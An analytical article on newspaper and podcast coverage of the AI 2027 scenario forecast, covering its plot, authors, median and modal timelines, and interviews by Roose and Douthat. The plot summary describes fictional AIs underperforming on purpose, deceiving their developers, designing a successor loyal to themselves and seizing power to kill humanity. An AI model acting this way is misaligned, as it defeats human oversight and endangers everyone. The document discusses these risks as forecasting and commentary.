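# How newspaper columnists and interviewers treated the AI 2027 scenario

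## What AI 2027 forecast and who wrote it

AI 2027 is a month-by-month story about the near future of artificial intelligence. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published it as a website on 3 April 2025. The story opens in mid-2025, when AI systems are useful but clumsy assistants. By the end of 2027 their successors are superintelligent, meaning much better than the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. By 2030 they have either killed nearly everyone or made the world rich under the control of a small committee. The authors call the work a scenario forecast, which is a forecast told as one detailed story. They think the story is plausible but don't expect every detail to come true.

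Columnists, essayists and interviewers began discussing AI 2027 in its first week and were still arguing about it late in 2026. They disagreed about whether a story with invented companies could count as a forecast, and about what the authors had committed themselves to by putting a year in the title.

### The plot

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is set mostly at OpenBrain, a fictional American company that stands in for whichever real one is ahead. Its Chinese rival is DeepCent. OpenBrain aims to build AI that is good at AI research, so that each model helps make the next. In early 2026, a model called Agent-1 lets the company improve its training methods 50 percent faster than its staff could without AI help. Agent-2, in January 2027, triples the pace, and OpenBrain keeps it in-house. A month later, Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the file of numbers that makes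 up a trained model, and the American lead shrinks.

In the scenario, Agent-3 fully automates programming in March 2027. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times normal speed. Research goes only about four times faster, because experiments still need computing power and someone still has to choose which ones to run. Agent-4, which arrives in September, is better at choosing experiments too. Its 300,000 copies make a year's worth of progress in training methods every week. AI is then doing the research that improves AI, a feedback loop that researchers call an intelligence explosion.

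Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals other than those its developers intended. In the story, this happens because training rewarded success at hard tasks, and outside a narrow area the trainers could not tell honest answers from ones that only looked honest. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety research, which suggests that the model had been underperforming on purpose. Using tools that read its internal activity, the researchers also find it dwelling on deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to. The safety team writes a memo, and in October a whistleblower leaks it to The New York Times. A committee of executives and government officials must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with DeepCent two months behind.

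The story splits here, and readers of the website choose a branch. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. Agent-5 makes itself indispensable to officials and generals, and in 2028 both countries give their AIs special economic zones full of robot factories. The American and Chinese systems then negotiate a peace treaty under which one jointly designed AI replaces them both. The humans celebrate, unaware that the new system serves neither country. In mid-2030 it releases biological weapons in major cities, and drones hunt down the survivors.

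In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the links between Agent-4's copies, brings in several dozen outside researchers, catches the isolated copies telling contradictory lies, and shuts the model down. It then builds new models that reason in plain English, so that staff can read any plotting as it happens. Meanwhile, the president forces the other leading American companies to sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. A superintelligence that obeys the committee arrives in April 2028 and makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, which is misaligned. Poverty ends, China becomes a democracy, and people begin to settle the solar system, though a tiny group still controls the AIs.

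In *50*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Eli Lifland, one of the authors, explained to Filan (2026) why the scenario has two endings. The team wanted to work out what success would look like, and feared that a single ending would make them seem surer of doom than they were. They also tried to write a slowdown that gave researchers more than a few months to solve the problem, but could not find a version with geopolitics they found believable. The hopeful ending therefore depends on luck, as Lifland agreed. He did not dispute Filan's suggestion that the authors thought the race ending was more likely.

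### Four milestones

About a week before AI 2027 was published, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, visited the project's office. His account of the visit also ran in The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, wrote four abbreviations on a whiteboard, SC > SAR > SIAR > ASI, and gave Roose a rough date for each. An appendix to the scenario gives exact months for the "race" ending, and a summary by the AI Futures Project estimates how many times faster training methods improve at each step than they would with human researchers alone.

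| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date Kokotajlo gave Roose | Month in the race ending | Research multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | The work of the best human programmers in AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | Early 2027 | March 2027 | 4 |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | The same for every intellectual task in AI research | Mid-2027 | August 2027 | 25 |
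| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | Late 2027 or early 2028 | November 2027 | 250 |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | Every intellectual task, much better than the best human | "A short hop" after that | December 2027 | 2,000 |

The gaps shrink from five months to three to one because of the multipliers. For each step, Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated how long human researchers would need unaided, then shortened the estimate to account for help from the AI already built. A step that would take people ten years takes about five months at a multiplier of 25. Every later date therefore depends on the first. If the superhuman coder arrives in 2030, none of the later steps can happen in 2027, and Kokotajlo and colleagues add that they would also expect those steps to take longer.

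### The authors and their method

Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and left in 2024 because he thought it was behaving recklessly. He was already known as a forecaster for a 2021 blog post about the years to 2026. Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a prediction contest. Thomas Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and Romeo Dean was a computer science student at Harvard. The fifth author, Scott Alexander, writes the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten.

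Lifland told Filan that he wrote the first draft of AI 2027 in early 2024 with a little help from Kokotajlo, who supplied the overall vision and much of the broad narrative. Larsen joined around the middle of that year. Dean worked part-time and handled the forecasts of computing power and security. Alexander spent the least time of the five authors, but Lifland thought he probably contributed a great deal to the project's success by rewriting several drafts, including the last, to make them engaging. The website credits Alexander with the "fun parts" and his co-authors with the boring ones.

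Kokotajlo and colleagues say they began with the period up to mid-2025, then repeatedly asked what would happen next and wrote the following period until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started again, several times. They say they were not aiming for any particular outcome. They wrote the race ending first and later added the slowdown branch to show a more hopeful course from roughly the same starting point.

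The authors used two kinds of outside input in their drafts. One was a war game, or tabletop exercise, in which 8 to 14 people spend four hours playing out the arrival of advanced AI. By the authors' count, about 25 of these games informed the scenario. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. The game starts in April 2027 of the story, when a superhuman coder has been built and China already has it. The authors chose that point because they considered it the last in the plot that came anywhere near a robust prediction. The games could therefore inform the later chapters, on how governments and companies might react, but could not test whether such a coder would exist by then, which most of the sceptics doubted.

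More than a hundred people also commented on the text, including dozens of specialists in AI policy or the technology itself. The acknowledgements list Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who publicly recommended the scenario while remarking that nobody has a crystal ball, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of claims that human-level AI is near. The people listed reviewed the text but did not necessarily agree with it.

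The team published numerical forecasts alongside the story. For computing power, the numbers more or less came first and the story illustrated them. The forecasts of when AI would automate coding, and how fast things would move afterwards, came late. Lifland told Filan that these affected the spacing of some milestones but mainly served to explain the team's reasoning, since moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. The year in the title came from Kokotajlo's own expectation when the drafting began.

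Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote on the front page that "our goal is predictive accuracy" and that the scenario was not a recommendation. An appendix repeats the disclaimer for the slowdown ending, which a reader might otherwise mistake for a plan. They called the scenario their best guess, but also called the task impossible, comparable to predicting the course of a third world war. They warned that the forecast was much less certain after 2026, because from then on AI would be speeding up its own development. Even with the starting point fixed, they thought progress from an AI that does most of a research engineer's job to one that beats all humans at everything could be up to five times slower or faster than in the scenario.

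"Predictive accuracy" is an odd aim for a narrative this detailed, since each added detail makes the whole less likely to come true. Lifland told Filan that the team tried to give its most likely view on the large points, such as timing, misalignment and government involvement, and then filled in details it knew to be improbable. He recalled that the specific goals the AIs develop in the story had perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance of being right. Choosing the most likely event at every step would have made the story too calm. If something drastic has a 3 percent chance of happening in any given month, a writer who always picks the most likely course will leave it out every month, yet the chance of at least one such event over two years is about 52 percent. Lifland thought in hindsight that the team had probably included too few shocks, though he conceded that each one would have given critics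 something to point at.

### The most likely year and the median year

Most of the later confusion about AI 2027 comes from the difference between two summaries of a forecast. The most likely year (statisticians say the mode) is the single year with the highest probability. The median year is the one by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. For an event that could come soon but could also take decades, the two can lie years apart. An invented forecast shows how:

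| Year | Chance that the event happens in that year | Chance that it has happened by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2% | 2% |
| 2026 | 7% | 9% |
| 2027 | 18% | 27% |
| 2028 | 13% | 40% |
| 2029 | 9% | 49% |
| 2030 | 7% | 56% |
| 2031 | 5% | 61% |
| Later, or never | 39%, spread thinly over many years | |

In this forecast, 2027 is the most likely single year, but the median is 2030, because the cumulative probability first passes 50 percent during that year. Someone who holds this forecast can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while giving a 73 percent chance that the event will not have happened by the end of 2027.

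AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* later gave the team's actual median forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, though writers define the term differently. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 from late 2022 until February 2025, when he moved it to 2028, two months before AI 2027 was published. Lifland's median at publication was 2031. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), one of the scenario's technical supplements, written with the forecasting company FutureSearch, gives fuller figures for an earlier milestone, the superhuman coder. Nikola Jurkovic was not one of the five who signed the scenario.

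| Forecaster, April 2025 | Milestone | Median year | Range with an 80 percent chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AGI | 2028 | not given |
| Lifland | AGI | 2031 | not given |
| Jurkovic | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| FutureSearch | Superhuman coder | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

None of these medians is 2027. The story's superhuman coder appears in March of that year, earlier than all three medians for it, and FutureSearch put the chance of one by 2027 at only about one in ten. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch later explained in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* why his company expected a longer wait, while praising the other forecasters' work. The title does have some support, because Lifland and Jurkovic reported that every version of their model made 2027 one of the most likely years for a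 superhuman coder to arrive. This is a slightly weaker claim than Kokotajlo's own view, as Alexander described it, that 2027 was the most likely year.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, published at the launch, is subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". In it, Alexander answered "sort of no" to the question of whether the team really expected things to move so fast. They had kept the story in 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered that the most likely year, and because "it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested that readers treat it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events would move more slowly in about four out of five possible futures.

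Kokotajlo put it more plainly in the New York Times column, which The Star reprinted. He told Roose that AI would be "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". A columnist who treated this as the forecast was quoting its lead author correctly. The medians were in the supplement and on Alexander's blog, but the authors did not add a note on the difference to the scenario's front page until 22 November 2025.

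### Opinion writing on AI catastrophe

The idea that AI might destroy humanity was already familiar to newspaper readers when AI 2027 appeared. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed it. Press commentary focused on the famous signatories, whether AI companies wanted publicity or regulation that suited them, and whether talk of extinction distracted from harms already happening. AI 2027 gave a date for the disaster and an account of how it would come about. The 2023 statement had included neither, so columnists had little in it to check.

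Opinion writing about AI 2027 took several forms. A signed column is by a regular writer, who may report as well as argue, and its placement can make it look like news. Roose's column ran among the news in the technology section of The New York Times, while The Star labeled the same text "Opinion." Guest essays come from outsiders, often with expertise or a cause, while an editorial is unsigned and gives the publication's view. In an opinion-section interview, such as New York Times columnist Ross Douthat's with Kokotajlo, the forecaster makes his case largely in his own words and the host's views come through in the questions. News reports are not opinion writing, but columnists often started from their headlines about the authors' dates.

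## The first newspaper columns, April 2025

Kevin Roose's column appeared in The New York Times on 3 April 2025, the same day as AI 2027. He had met the authors the week before, so newspaper readers could read his account of the scenario before they saw the website.

### Kevin Roose's column

Roose's column, as reprinted in The Star, opens with the scenario's events in 2027. Chinese spies have stolen American AI secrets, the White House is rushing to retaliate, and engineers at a leading lab have found their models deceiving them. Roose then told readers that these were not scenes from a science fiction screenplay, but further down he called AI 2027 "rigorously researched science fiction" that used its authors' best guesses as plot points. The two descriptions seem to conflict. Roose presumably meant that the authors believed in their plot, which screenwriters need not do, but he didn't say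 whether research can make fiction a forecast.

Roose's evidence that the work was rigorous was mostly about the people behind it. He wrote that the group had spent nearly a year refining hundreds of predictions, that Lifland had a good forecasting record, and that several predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 blog post had proved "prescient". He did not explain how the group had arrived at its dates or mention the technical supplements.

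Roose described the office, a small room in Constellation, a Berkeley co-working space where several AI safety groups rent desks. Kokotajlo stood at the whiteboard in a tan military-style jacket and went through the milestones. Roose commented that it all sounded fantastical because it was. The AI tools of April 2025, he wrote, could "barely order a burrito on DoorDash without getting stuck". He added that Kokotajlo and Lifland expected such weaknesses to shrink quickly once AI was good enough at coding to speed up AI research.

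The only outside expert in the column is Ali Farhadi, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, a research lab in Seattle. Farhadi had reviewed the report and told Roose that the forecast didn't seem "grounded in scientific evidence", or in how AI was really developing. Roose printed no reply from the authors. Farhadi's criticism is hard to assess because the quotation doesn't specify which step he rejected. The authors had published their evidence, which was largely trends in benchmark scores and estimates of how far benchmarks fall short of real work. A critic could doubt that the trends would last or call the estimates guesswork, and each objection would need a different answer.

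Roose conceded that some of the group's views were extreme. He gave an example in brackets: Kokotajlo had told him the previous year that he saw a 70 percent chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity. This presented the number to readers as a fact about Kokotajlo's temperament. Roose also noted that both men had ties to effective altruism, a philosophical movement whose members had been issuing dire warnings about AI for years. But he also argued the other side, pointing out that some of the largest technology companies were already planning for a world after AGI, and that earlier predictions that had seemed crazy, such as machines passing the Turing test, had come true.

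Roose gave his own view at the end of his column. He agreed that powerful AI was coming soon. Elmer-DeWitt, in *Kevin Roose has seen the future of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes him as expecting one or more companies to claim AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. This was a weaker prediction than Kokotajlo's, because a company can claim AGI without having it. But Roose wasn't convinced that superhuman coders would automatically pick up the other skills needed for general intelligence, and he distrusted forecasts of smooth progress without bottlenecks. He also worried that dramatized predictions could slide into apocalyptic fantasy or leave out boring outcomes in which AI mostly behaves well. He still thought the exercise was worth doing, because if powerful AI was close, people would have to start imagining very strange futures.

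Most of Roose's piece is reporting. He traveled to an office, interviewed two people and called a critic, and only the last few paragraphs are mainly opinion. Newspapers labeled the piece differently. The Times put it in the technology section, while The Star labeled it "Opinion" but filed it under Tech News. The Financial Express, an Indian business daily, ran it in Kochi on 5 April as *A Leading AI Lab Predicts the Forthcoming Gloom* (Roose, 2025). The AI Futures Project is not a lab and does not build AI. The words "a leading AI lab" come from Roose's opening scene, where they describe the scenario's fictional company, so the headline writer seems to have confused that company with the group that wrote the scenario.

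A reader in Malaysia thus knew that the article was one man's view, while a reader in Kochi could reasonably think that an AI company was warning the public about its own products. The label mattered more here than it would on an ordinary technology column because Roose opened with invented events in the present tense, and only the next paragraph could correct a reader who took the article for straight news.

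### From coding to everything else

Roose and Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, interviewed Kokotajlo a week later on their New York Times podcast, Hard Fork. The episode, *Big Tech's Tariff Chaos + A.I. 2027 + Llama Drama* (2025), contains much that did not fit in the column, including better objections.

Roose said disbelief was the reaction he had met most often while reporting. One prominent AI researcher had thought the scenario was an April Fool's joke. Kokotajlo's advice to such people was to "go write your own damn scenario". He argued that they would either assume AI progress was about to stall, which he would criticize as unrealistic, or write something just as outlandish. This is a fair reply to someone who expects superintelligence by 2030 but finds the plot silly, and a weaker one to someone who expects a stall. Kokotajlo accepted that expecting a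 stall was reasonable, though he did not think it the most likely outcome.

David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had sent Roose a sharper version of the doubt Roose expressed in the column. Autor expected humanity to build AGI eventually, but he wrote that he did not believe "swimming faster and faster allows you to fly". He thought language models were an extremely powerful form of one part of human cognition, and that strengthening that part would not supply the missing ones.

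Kokotajlo shared Roose's doubt that coding ability would turn into general ability by itself. The scenario's superhuman coder is not AGI, he said, and may still lack research judgment or the ability to work in teams of thousands. But it carries out human researchers' instructions so quickly that within about half a year the company has trained new systems with the missing skills. Several further changes in the basic design of AI follow before the end of 2027. The scenario therefore depends on how much faster research goes once coding takes almost no effort, which Kokotajlo admitted was uncertain.

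The blogger Steve Newman discussed Roose's other worry, about bottlenecks, more fully, and Kokotajlo and colleagues summarized his argument in a round-up of the first weeks' reactions. Newman relied on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering which says that speeding up part of a job helps only until the remaining part takes up most of the time. Kokotajlo and colleagues had estimated that people working without AI would need about a hundred years to reach full superintelligence, and AI 2027 fits this work into roughly one. If AI could not speed up 1 percent of the work, that part alone would take a year. Newman thought that at least one such bottleneck was bound to turn up.

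In reply, the authors endorsed a comment by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Greenblatt argued that once an AI is better than the best human at every research task, no slow human work remains, and the remaining constraint is computing power, which experiments use up however clever the experimenter is. He granted that this constraint could be very important, but thought that superhuman judgment might make a fixed supply of computing power more than a hundred times as useful. He reached that figure by guessing that the best employees of AI companies use computing power ten times as well as the median one, and then assuming that an AI could be ahead of the best by twice that gap, a level of skill that nobody has observed.

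On Hard Fork, Kokotajlo also gave a more cautious forecast than the one in the column. When one of the hosts asked what was very likely to happen in the next couple of years, he objected to the phrase "very likely" and gave a 50 percent chance that a superhuman coder, the first milestone, would exist by the end of 2027. The column had carried his unqualified prediction about the last milestone.

One criticism discussed on the podcast came from Saffron Huang, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who had written on X that the scenario was highly counterproductive because such a vivid account of a bad future could help to bring it about. Kokotajlo said the team had worried about this from the start. He recalled that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had publicly credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for predicting AI doom, with speeding up AGI by drawing attention to it. Kokotajlo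 was gambling that enough people would react well to an open warning, and he had lost faith in quiet negotiation among insiders. Huang's objection is unusual in that it gets stronger as the scenario becomes more persuasive, whereas Farhadi's complaint, if correct, would have been a reason to worry less about the scenario's influence on serious researchers.

### Podcasts, newsletters and foreign papers

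After Roose's column, much of the discussion in the first month took place on podcasts and in newsletters. The round-up by Kokotajlo and colleagues includes interviews with Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster, and Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast has a following in the AI industry. An hour-long interview gives a guest time to explain that 2027 is his most likely year but not his median, a distinction that usually doesn't fit in a one-sentence newspaper quotation.

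The election forecaster Nate Silver and the writer Maria Konnikova discussed the scenario on their podcast, Risky Business. By the authors' account, they mostly summarized it, and their main disagreement was over whether an AI could manipulate people as well as the plot requires. Silver, who plays poker, as does Konnikova, pointed out that good players learn to resist manipulation. Konnikova answered that this is easy at a poker table, where everyone knows the others are trying to win their money, but much harder in ordinary life, where a stranger may be offering an honest deal. The authors replied that their broad forecast would stand even if AI turned out to be bad at manipulation.

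Commentators also tested the scenario against the steep tariffs President Trump had just announced, which it did not mention. Azeem Azhar, who writes the newsletter Exponential View, calculated that the tariffs could raise the cost of an advanced AI data center by 15 to 17 percent or more. The authors answered that the computing power used to train the largest AI systems was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a company that can buy 17 percent less computing power than planned falls about seven weeks behind. Kokotajlo similarly estimated on Hard Fork that if computing power cost 30 percent more, research might go 15 percent slower and the milestones would arrive a few months late. The authors conceded that a full recession might matter more.

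Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, interviewed Kokotajlo and Lifland for Lawfare, a website on law and national security, in *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025). Frazier said on 15 April that some reviewers had praised the report's creativity and clarity while others had doubted its "speculative leaps". Kokotajlo called the scenario one of many possible futures. Frazier most liked the authors' invitation to critics to write rival scenarios, which he compared to fan fiction.

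The Malaysian and Indian papers relied on Roose. Coverage elsewhere later became much wider. In the German comic essay *AI 2027 dieser Comic ordnet die angebliche KI Apokalypse ein*, Schneider wrote that nearly all of the country's media had reported on the scenario, from the news magazine Der Spiegel to a Protestant church weekly.

### The complaint about the buried lede

Some readers thought the early coverage had been too mild. Max Harms wrote *Thoughts on AI 2027* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit known for warning that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, though the essay speaks only for him. He began by saying he was annoyed at people "burying the lede", or putting the most important fact far down in a story. For Harms, that fact was that the authors saw a strong chance of all humans being "(effectively) dead in 6 years", and he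 agreed with them. He did not name any outlet.

Harms's summary fits Kokotajlo fairly well. Kokotajlo told Hard Fork that the team had considered the race ending, in which nearly everyone dies, the most probable one. He put the chance of catastrophe at 70 percent and the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 at about 50 percent. If the danger is the same whenever AGI arrives, that implies roughly a 35 percent chance that AGI arrives by then and causes a catastrophe. That figure includes disasters short of extinction. But Harms recalled Kokotajlo saying on a podcast that he was much less pessimistic about superintelligence built after 2030, which would raise the figure for early AGI. Lifland expected AGI about three years later than Kokotajlo did, so it is harder to say that he saw a strong chance of universal death by 2031.

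By this standard Roose did bury the lede. His column opens with espionage and deceptive software. The 70 percent figure comes in the middle, in brackets, and the possibility that everyone dies comes a few paragraphs from the end, when Roose asks what life might be like in 2030. Kokotajlo gazes out of the window and says "nonchalantly" that perhaps the sky would be full of pollution and the people would be dead. The placement of these facts is a matter of judgment, but Roose also left out how the scenario ends. He wrote that it ends in late 2027, with Agent-4 threatening to go rogue. The scenario splits into two branches at that point, and in one of them humanity is killed years later. A reader of The Star would have taken human extinction for a stray remark in an interview, when it was how the scenario ended in the branch its authors thought more likely.

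*AI 2027* did not make the killing of humans prominent either. It opens with a comparison to the Industrial Revolution, a claim that Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, dismissed as pure speculation, and it puts the killing at the end of one branch. When Frazier asked for the best and worst cases, Kokotajlo said that things would turn out either really good or "really, really, really bad" for most humans, but he didn't say in that summary that they would die.

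Frazier had the opposite complaint to Harms's. He told his guests that people had reduced the debate to "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity, and that swapping such numbers "doesn't do anything for anyone". He wanted to hear about the steps. A column that led with Kokotajlo's 70 percent would have satisfied Harms but not Frazier. Frazier has a point about the number, since readers can't check it, but that doesn't excuse leaving out the ending, which is one of the steps he wanted to hear about.

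Harms also worried about the date. He predicted that people would look back on AI 2027 and say it had been too fast, because its authors had left out the unlikely shocks that delay most large projects. He wished they had warned readers of this more visibly. At launch, the scenario mentioned only in a footnote that its authors' median estimates were later than the dates in the story.

Kelsey Piper's Vox article, *One chilling forecast of our AI future is getting wide attention* (2025), came out on 23 May, after the authors had already replied to Harms, so he can't have been complaining about it. Unlike Roose's column, it starts with what had already happened. Within a few years, AI systems had gone from writing a few reasonable sentences to writing full think tank reports of reasonable quality, and from writing no code to writing mediocre code. Piper then asked readers to imagine that a company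 would build a model especially for training other models, use it to pull ahead of its rivals, and release AI in 2026 that could work more or less as an employee.

Piper's readers could tell fact from supposition, which Roose's readers could not do in his first paragraph. But her account starts with real products and moves forward a year at a time, so it takes longer to reach 2030. At the start of her piece, the only hint of how the story might end is the word "chilling" in the headline.

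## Ross Douthat's interviews with Kokotajlo and JD Vance, May 2025

Six weeks after Roose's column, another New York Times columnist, Ross Douthat, interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo for nearly an hour on his podcast, Interesting Times. Douthat is a conservative Catholic who writes about politics and religion, and the podcast is part of the paper's opinion section. The episode, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), came out on 15 May 2025 and also ran as an edited transcript headed "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination".

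Minutes into his interview, Kokotajlo said the scenario was a best guess that could prove too fast or too slow, and that he now expected "more like 2028 instead of 2027". Douthat welcomed the "extra year of human civilization". Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 in February, before AI 2027 came out, so he was not retreating under criticism. But the interview's headline and the newsletter in which Douthat promoted the episode the next day still used 2027, so anyone who read only those would not have known that the lead author expected a later year.

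### Jobs and the race with China

Kokotajlo compared an AI agent to a remote worker who goes off with a task and comes back when it is done. He said most other jobs would still be safe when such agents first automated programming. Douthat added "for 18 months," and Kokotajlo agreed.

Douthat asked how a country could get richer while its people were losing their jobs. Kokotajlo answered that replacing a worker with AI hurts the worker but cuts the employer's costs, and that when this happens everywhere, prices fall and output soars. Douthat pointed out that in the usual economic story, displaced workers then move into new and better-paid jobs. Kokotajlo thought AGI would break that pattern because it could do the new jobs too. His argument holds only if AI is also cheaper than people in every new job, which he assumed. He expected the unemployed to protest, and companies and governments to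 "buy them off with handouts".

Kokotajlo asked Douthat to imagine that the United States and China both had superintelligence but only one used it in its economy and army. After a year or so, he said, that country would have the best products and weapons, perhaps including lasers that could shoot down the other's nuclear missiles. Douthat said each government would then fear a first strike, as in the worst years of the Cold War.

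Kokotajlo argued that superintelligence could undermine nuclear deterrence, mostly by saying that to doubt it was "sticking your head in the sand". He could not describe the weapons that would do this. Douthat called the argument reasonable and moved on, though it was one of the weaker parts of Kokotajlo's case. He did not ask about missiles on submarines, which are hard to find. The omission matters because Kokotajlo used the fear of China to explain why governments would remove every obstacle in the AIs' way.

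### Hidden goals and who would give the orders

Douthat asked where an AI would get goals that nobody had given it. Kokotajlo said that ordinary software might have a line of code that sets its goal, but these systems are more like "giant artificial brains". He said they grow in response to training and probably have no single place where a goal is stored. He compared them to a call center worker, who seems to want to solve your problem but may care more about whatever determines their pay. In AI 2027, where training rewards impressive research and catches only some lies, the AIs learn to value successful research, cooperation with their own copies and looking good.

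This is a clear account of how an AI could end up with goals its makers did not intend, but it doesn't show that those goals would be dangerous to everyone. A call center worker who cares mainly about a bonus is a nuisance. The interview moved from there to extinction in a few minutes, with less argument for this claim, its largest, than for any other. Douthat supplied the motive, suggesting that the AIs might want to expand research and construction into space and find humans superfluous. Kokotajlo said that they would then kill everyone. Douthat compared this to exterminating rabbits that made it harder to grow carrots, and Kokotajlo agreed.

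Douthat and Kokotajlo spent longer on what would happen if the AIs did obey. Kokotajlo described an "intelligence curse". Even a dictator has to treat people somewhat well today, because they supply the country's wealth and soldiers. Within about ten years, he thought, superintelligences and robots would supply both. There would be one to three "armies" of AIs, each controlled by the chief executive of the company that built it until the White House forced its way in, and the result would be something like an oligarchy. This fits badly with his earlier answer about handouts, since a government that doesn't need its people has less reason to buy them off. The handouts might come first and then stop, but Douthat did not ask about this.

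Kokotajlo's remedy was to treat AI like the United States Army, which is powerful but answers to elected officials. The comparison makes AI look safer than it is, because soldiers can refuse an unlawful order and an AI that reliably obeyed its owner would not. Kokotajlo said a democratic body would have to decide the AIs' goals, but he did not explain how it would take that decision away from the companies.

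### Douthat's doubts and Kokotajlo's replies

Douthat described his challenges as "pressure testing" in his own "limited, limited way". He said he was more sceptical of the scenario's speed than of its ending.

| Douthat's doubt | Kokotajlo's reply |
|---|---|
| People still control the land and supply chains, so robot plumbers would take five to ten years to go from a finished design to mass production | Governments afraid of China would set up special economic zones with no red tape. The United States turned car factories into bomber factories in a couple of years during the Second World War, and superintelligences might make robot factories in six months |
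| The newest models seem to be better at math but to hallucinate, or make things up, more often, so progress may involve trade-offs that limit it | Most hallucinations are mistakes and only some are lies. There will be obstacles on the way to superintelligence |
| An AI slightly better than an advertising agency at selling Coca-Cola could not control a democracy | He agreed, and said one has to ask case by case how much power a given skill brings |
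| People may prefer a human plumber or assistant, even when the AI is somewhat better | This is hard to predict, but his guess was still the scenario's pace. A delay of a few years would not help much if the AIs were deceiving the government all along |

Kokotajlo's best answer was about factories. His special economic zones deal with permits and zoning, which Douthat had raised from his experience writing about American politics, but they do not supply motors, metals or machine tools. The wartime example is better because a real economy reorganized that fast. But those factories were switching to aircraft that engineers already knew how to build, and the six-month figure was a guess about how much faster superintelligences would be than people. The reply makes Douthat's estimate of ten years seem slow, but it does not show that one year is enough. Kokotajlo called Douthat's estimate "a reasonable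 take".

Kokotajlo did worse on hallucination. Douthat had asked whether AI's mistakes would hold it back, without distinguishing mistakes from lies. Kokotajlo usefully separated the two, but then turned to reward hacking, in which an AI learns to get a good score without doing what its trainers wanted. That bears more on whether AI is safe than on how fast it improves. He came closer to an answer later, when Douthat asked about consciousness. He said the companies would train AIs to be very good at many tasks, and that nobody can be good at them without noticing their own errors. He was assuming that the training would work, which was what Douthat doubted.

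The Coca-Cola question was about persuasion, but Kokotajlo answered with the bomber factories. Persuasion matters to his own account of the special economic zones, in which superintelligences bring the president "wonderful forecasts" of what they could do without regulations. He could have said that a president who feared China would need little persuading, but that argument would again depend on the race with China, which Douthat had not challenged.

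Kokotajlo had no real answer to the preference for human workers. Douthat said that out of stubbornness he would keep hiring a human research assistant, even though the best models might already be better in some ways. Kokotajlo replied that we would find out how fast things go, then argued that the delay would hardly matter politically. That argument works against someone who takes slow adoption as proof that humans would stay in control, because the AIs could be deceiving the government about their goals even if few people let robots into their kitchens. But Kokotajlo conceded the point about speed and undervalued the extra time. Earlier in the conversation he had been glad that AIs were already telling detectable lies, because it gave companies "a couple of years" to find a lasting fix. Five extra years would surely still help, though less so once the AIs had learned to hide their lies.

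Douthat suggested that people were bad at regulating against dangers they had not experienced, so anyone who wanted limits on AI might have to hope for a fatal accident caused by a plain mistake. Kokotajlo hesitated to hope for deaths. He agreed that people learn from harsh experience but feared that in this case the first full-scale experience would also be the last. He said the small lies that chatbots already told were helpful to scientists but would not move a government to act.

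### The religious and film language

Douthat introduced Kokotajlo as a "herald of the apocalypse" and said that some kind of "machine god" might arrive by 2027. Kokotajlo replied, "Thanks for that introduction, I suppose." Douthat also asked when Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the Terminator films, would be "fully operational". References to The Matrix and Star Trek followed. At the end, Kokotajlo said he hoped he was very wrong, and Douthat signed off by promising to see him on the front lines of the Butlerian Jihad, the war against thinking machines in the backstory of the Dune novels.

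Douthat uses apocalyptic language about subjects he takes seriously, so "herald" is not simply mockery. His column *An Age of Extinction is Coming, Here's How to Survive* warned that the internet, smartphones and AI threaten whole cultures and peoples with extinction. But a reader who doesn't know his other work will hear a man announcing a prophecy, and people accept or reject prophecies according to whether they trust the prophet, usually without asking for the median forecast. The films are worse in this respect. They give the listener an instant picture of the danger, but from stories that everyone knows to be untrue. The threat in The Terminator is also an armed robot, whereas in AI 2027 it is for years a helpful system that officials trust.

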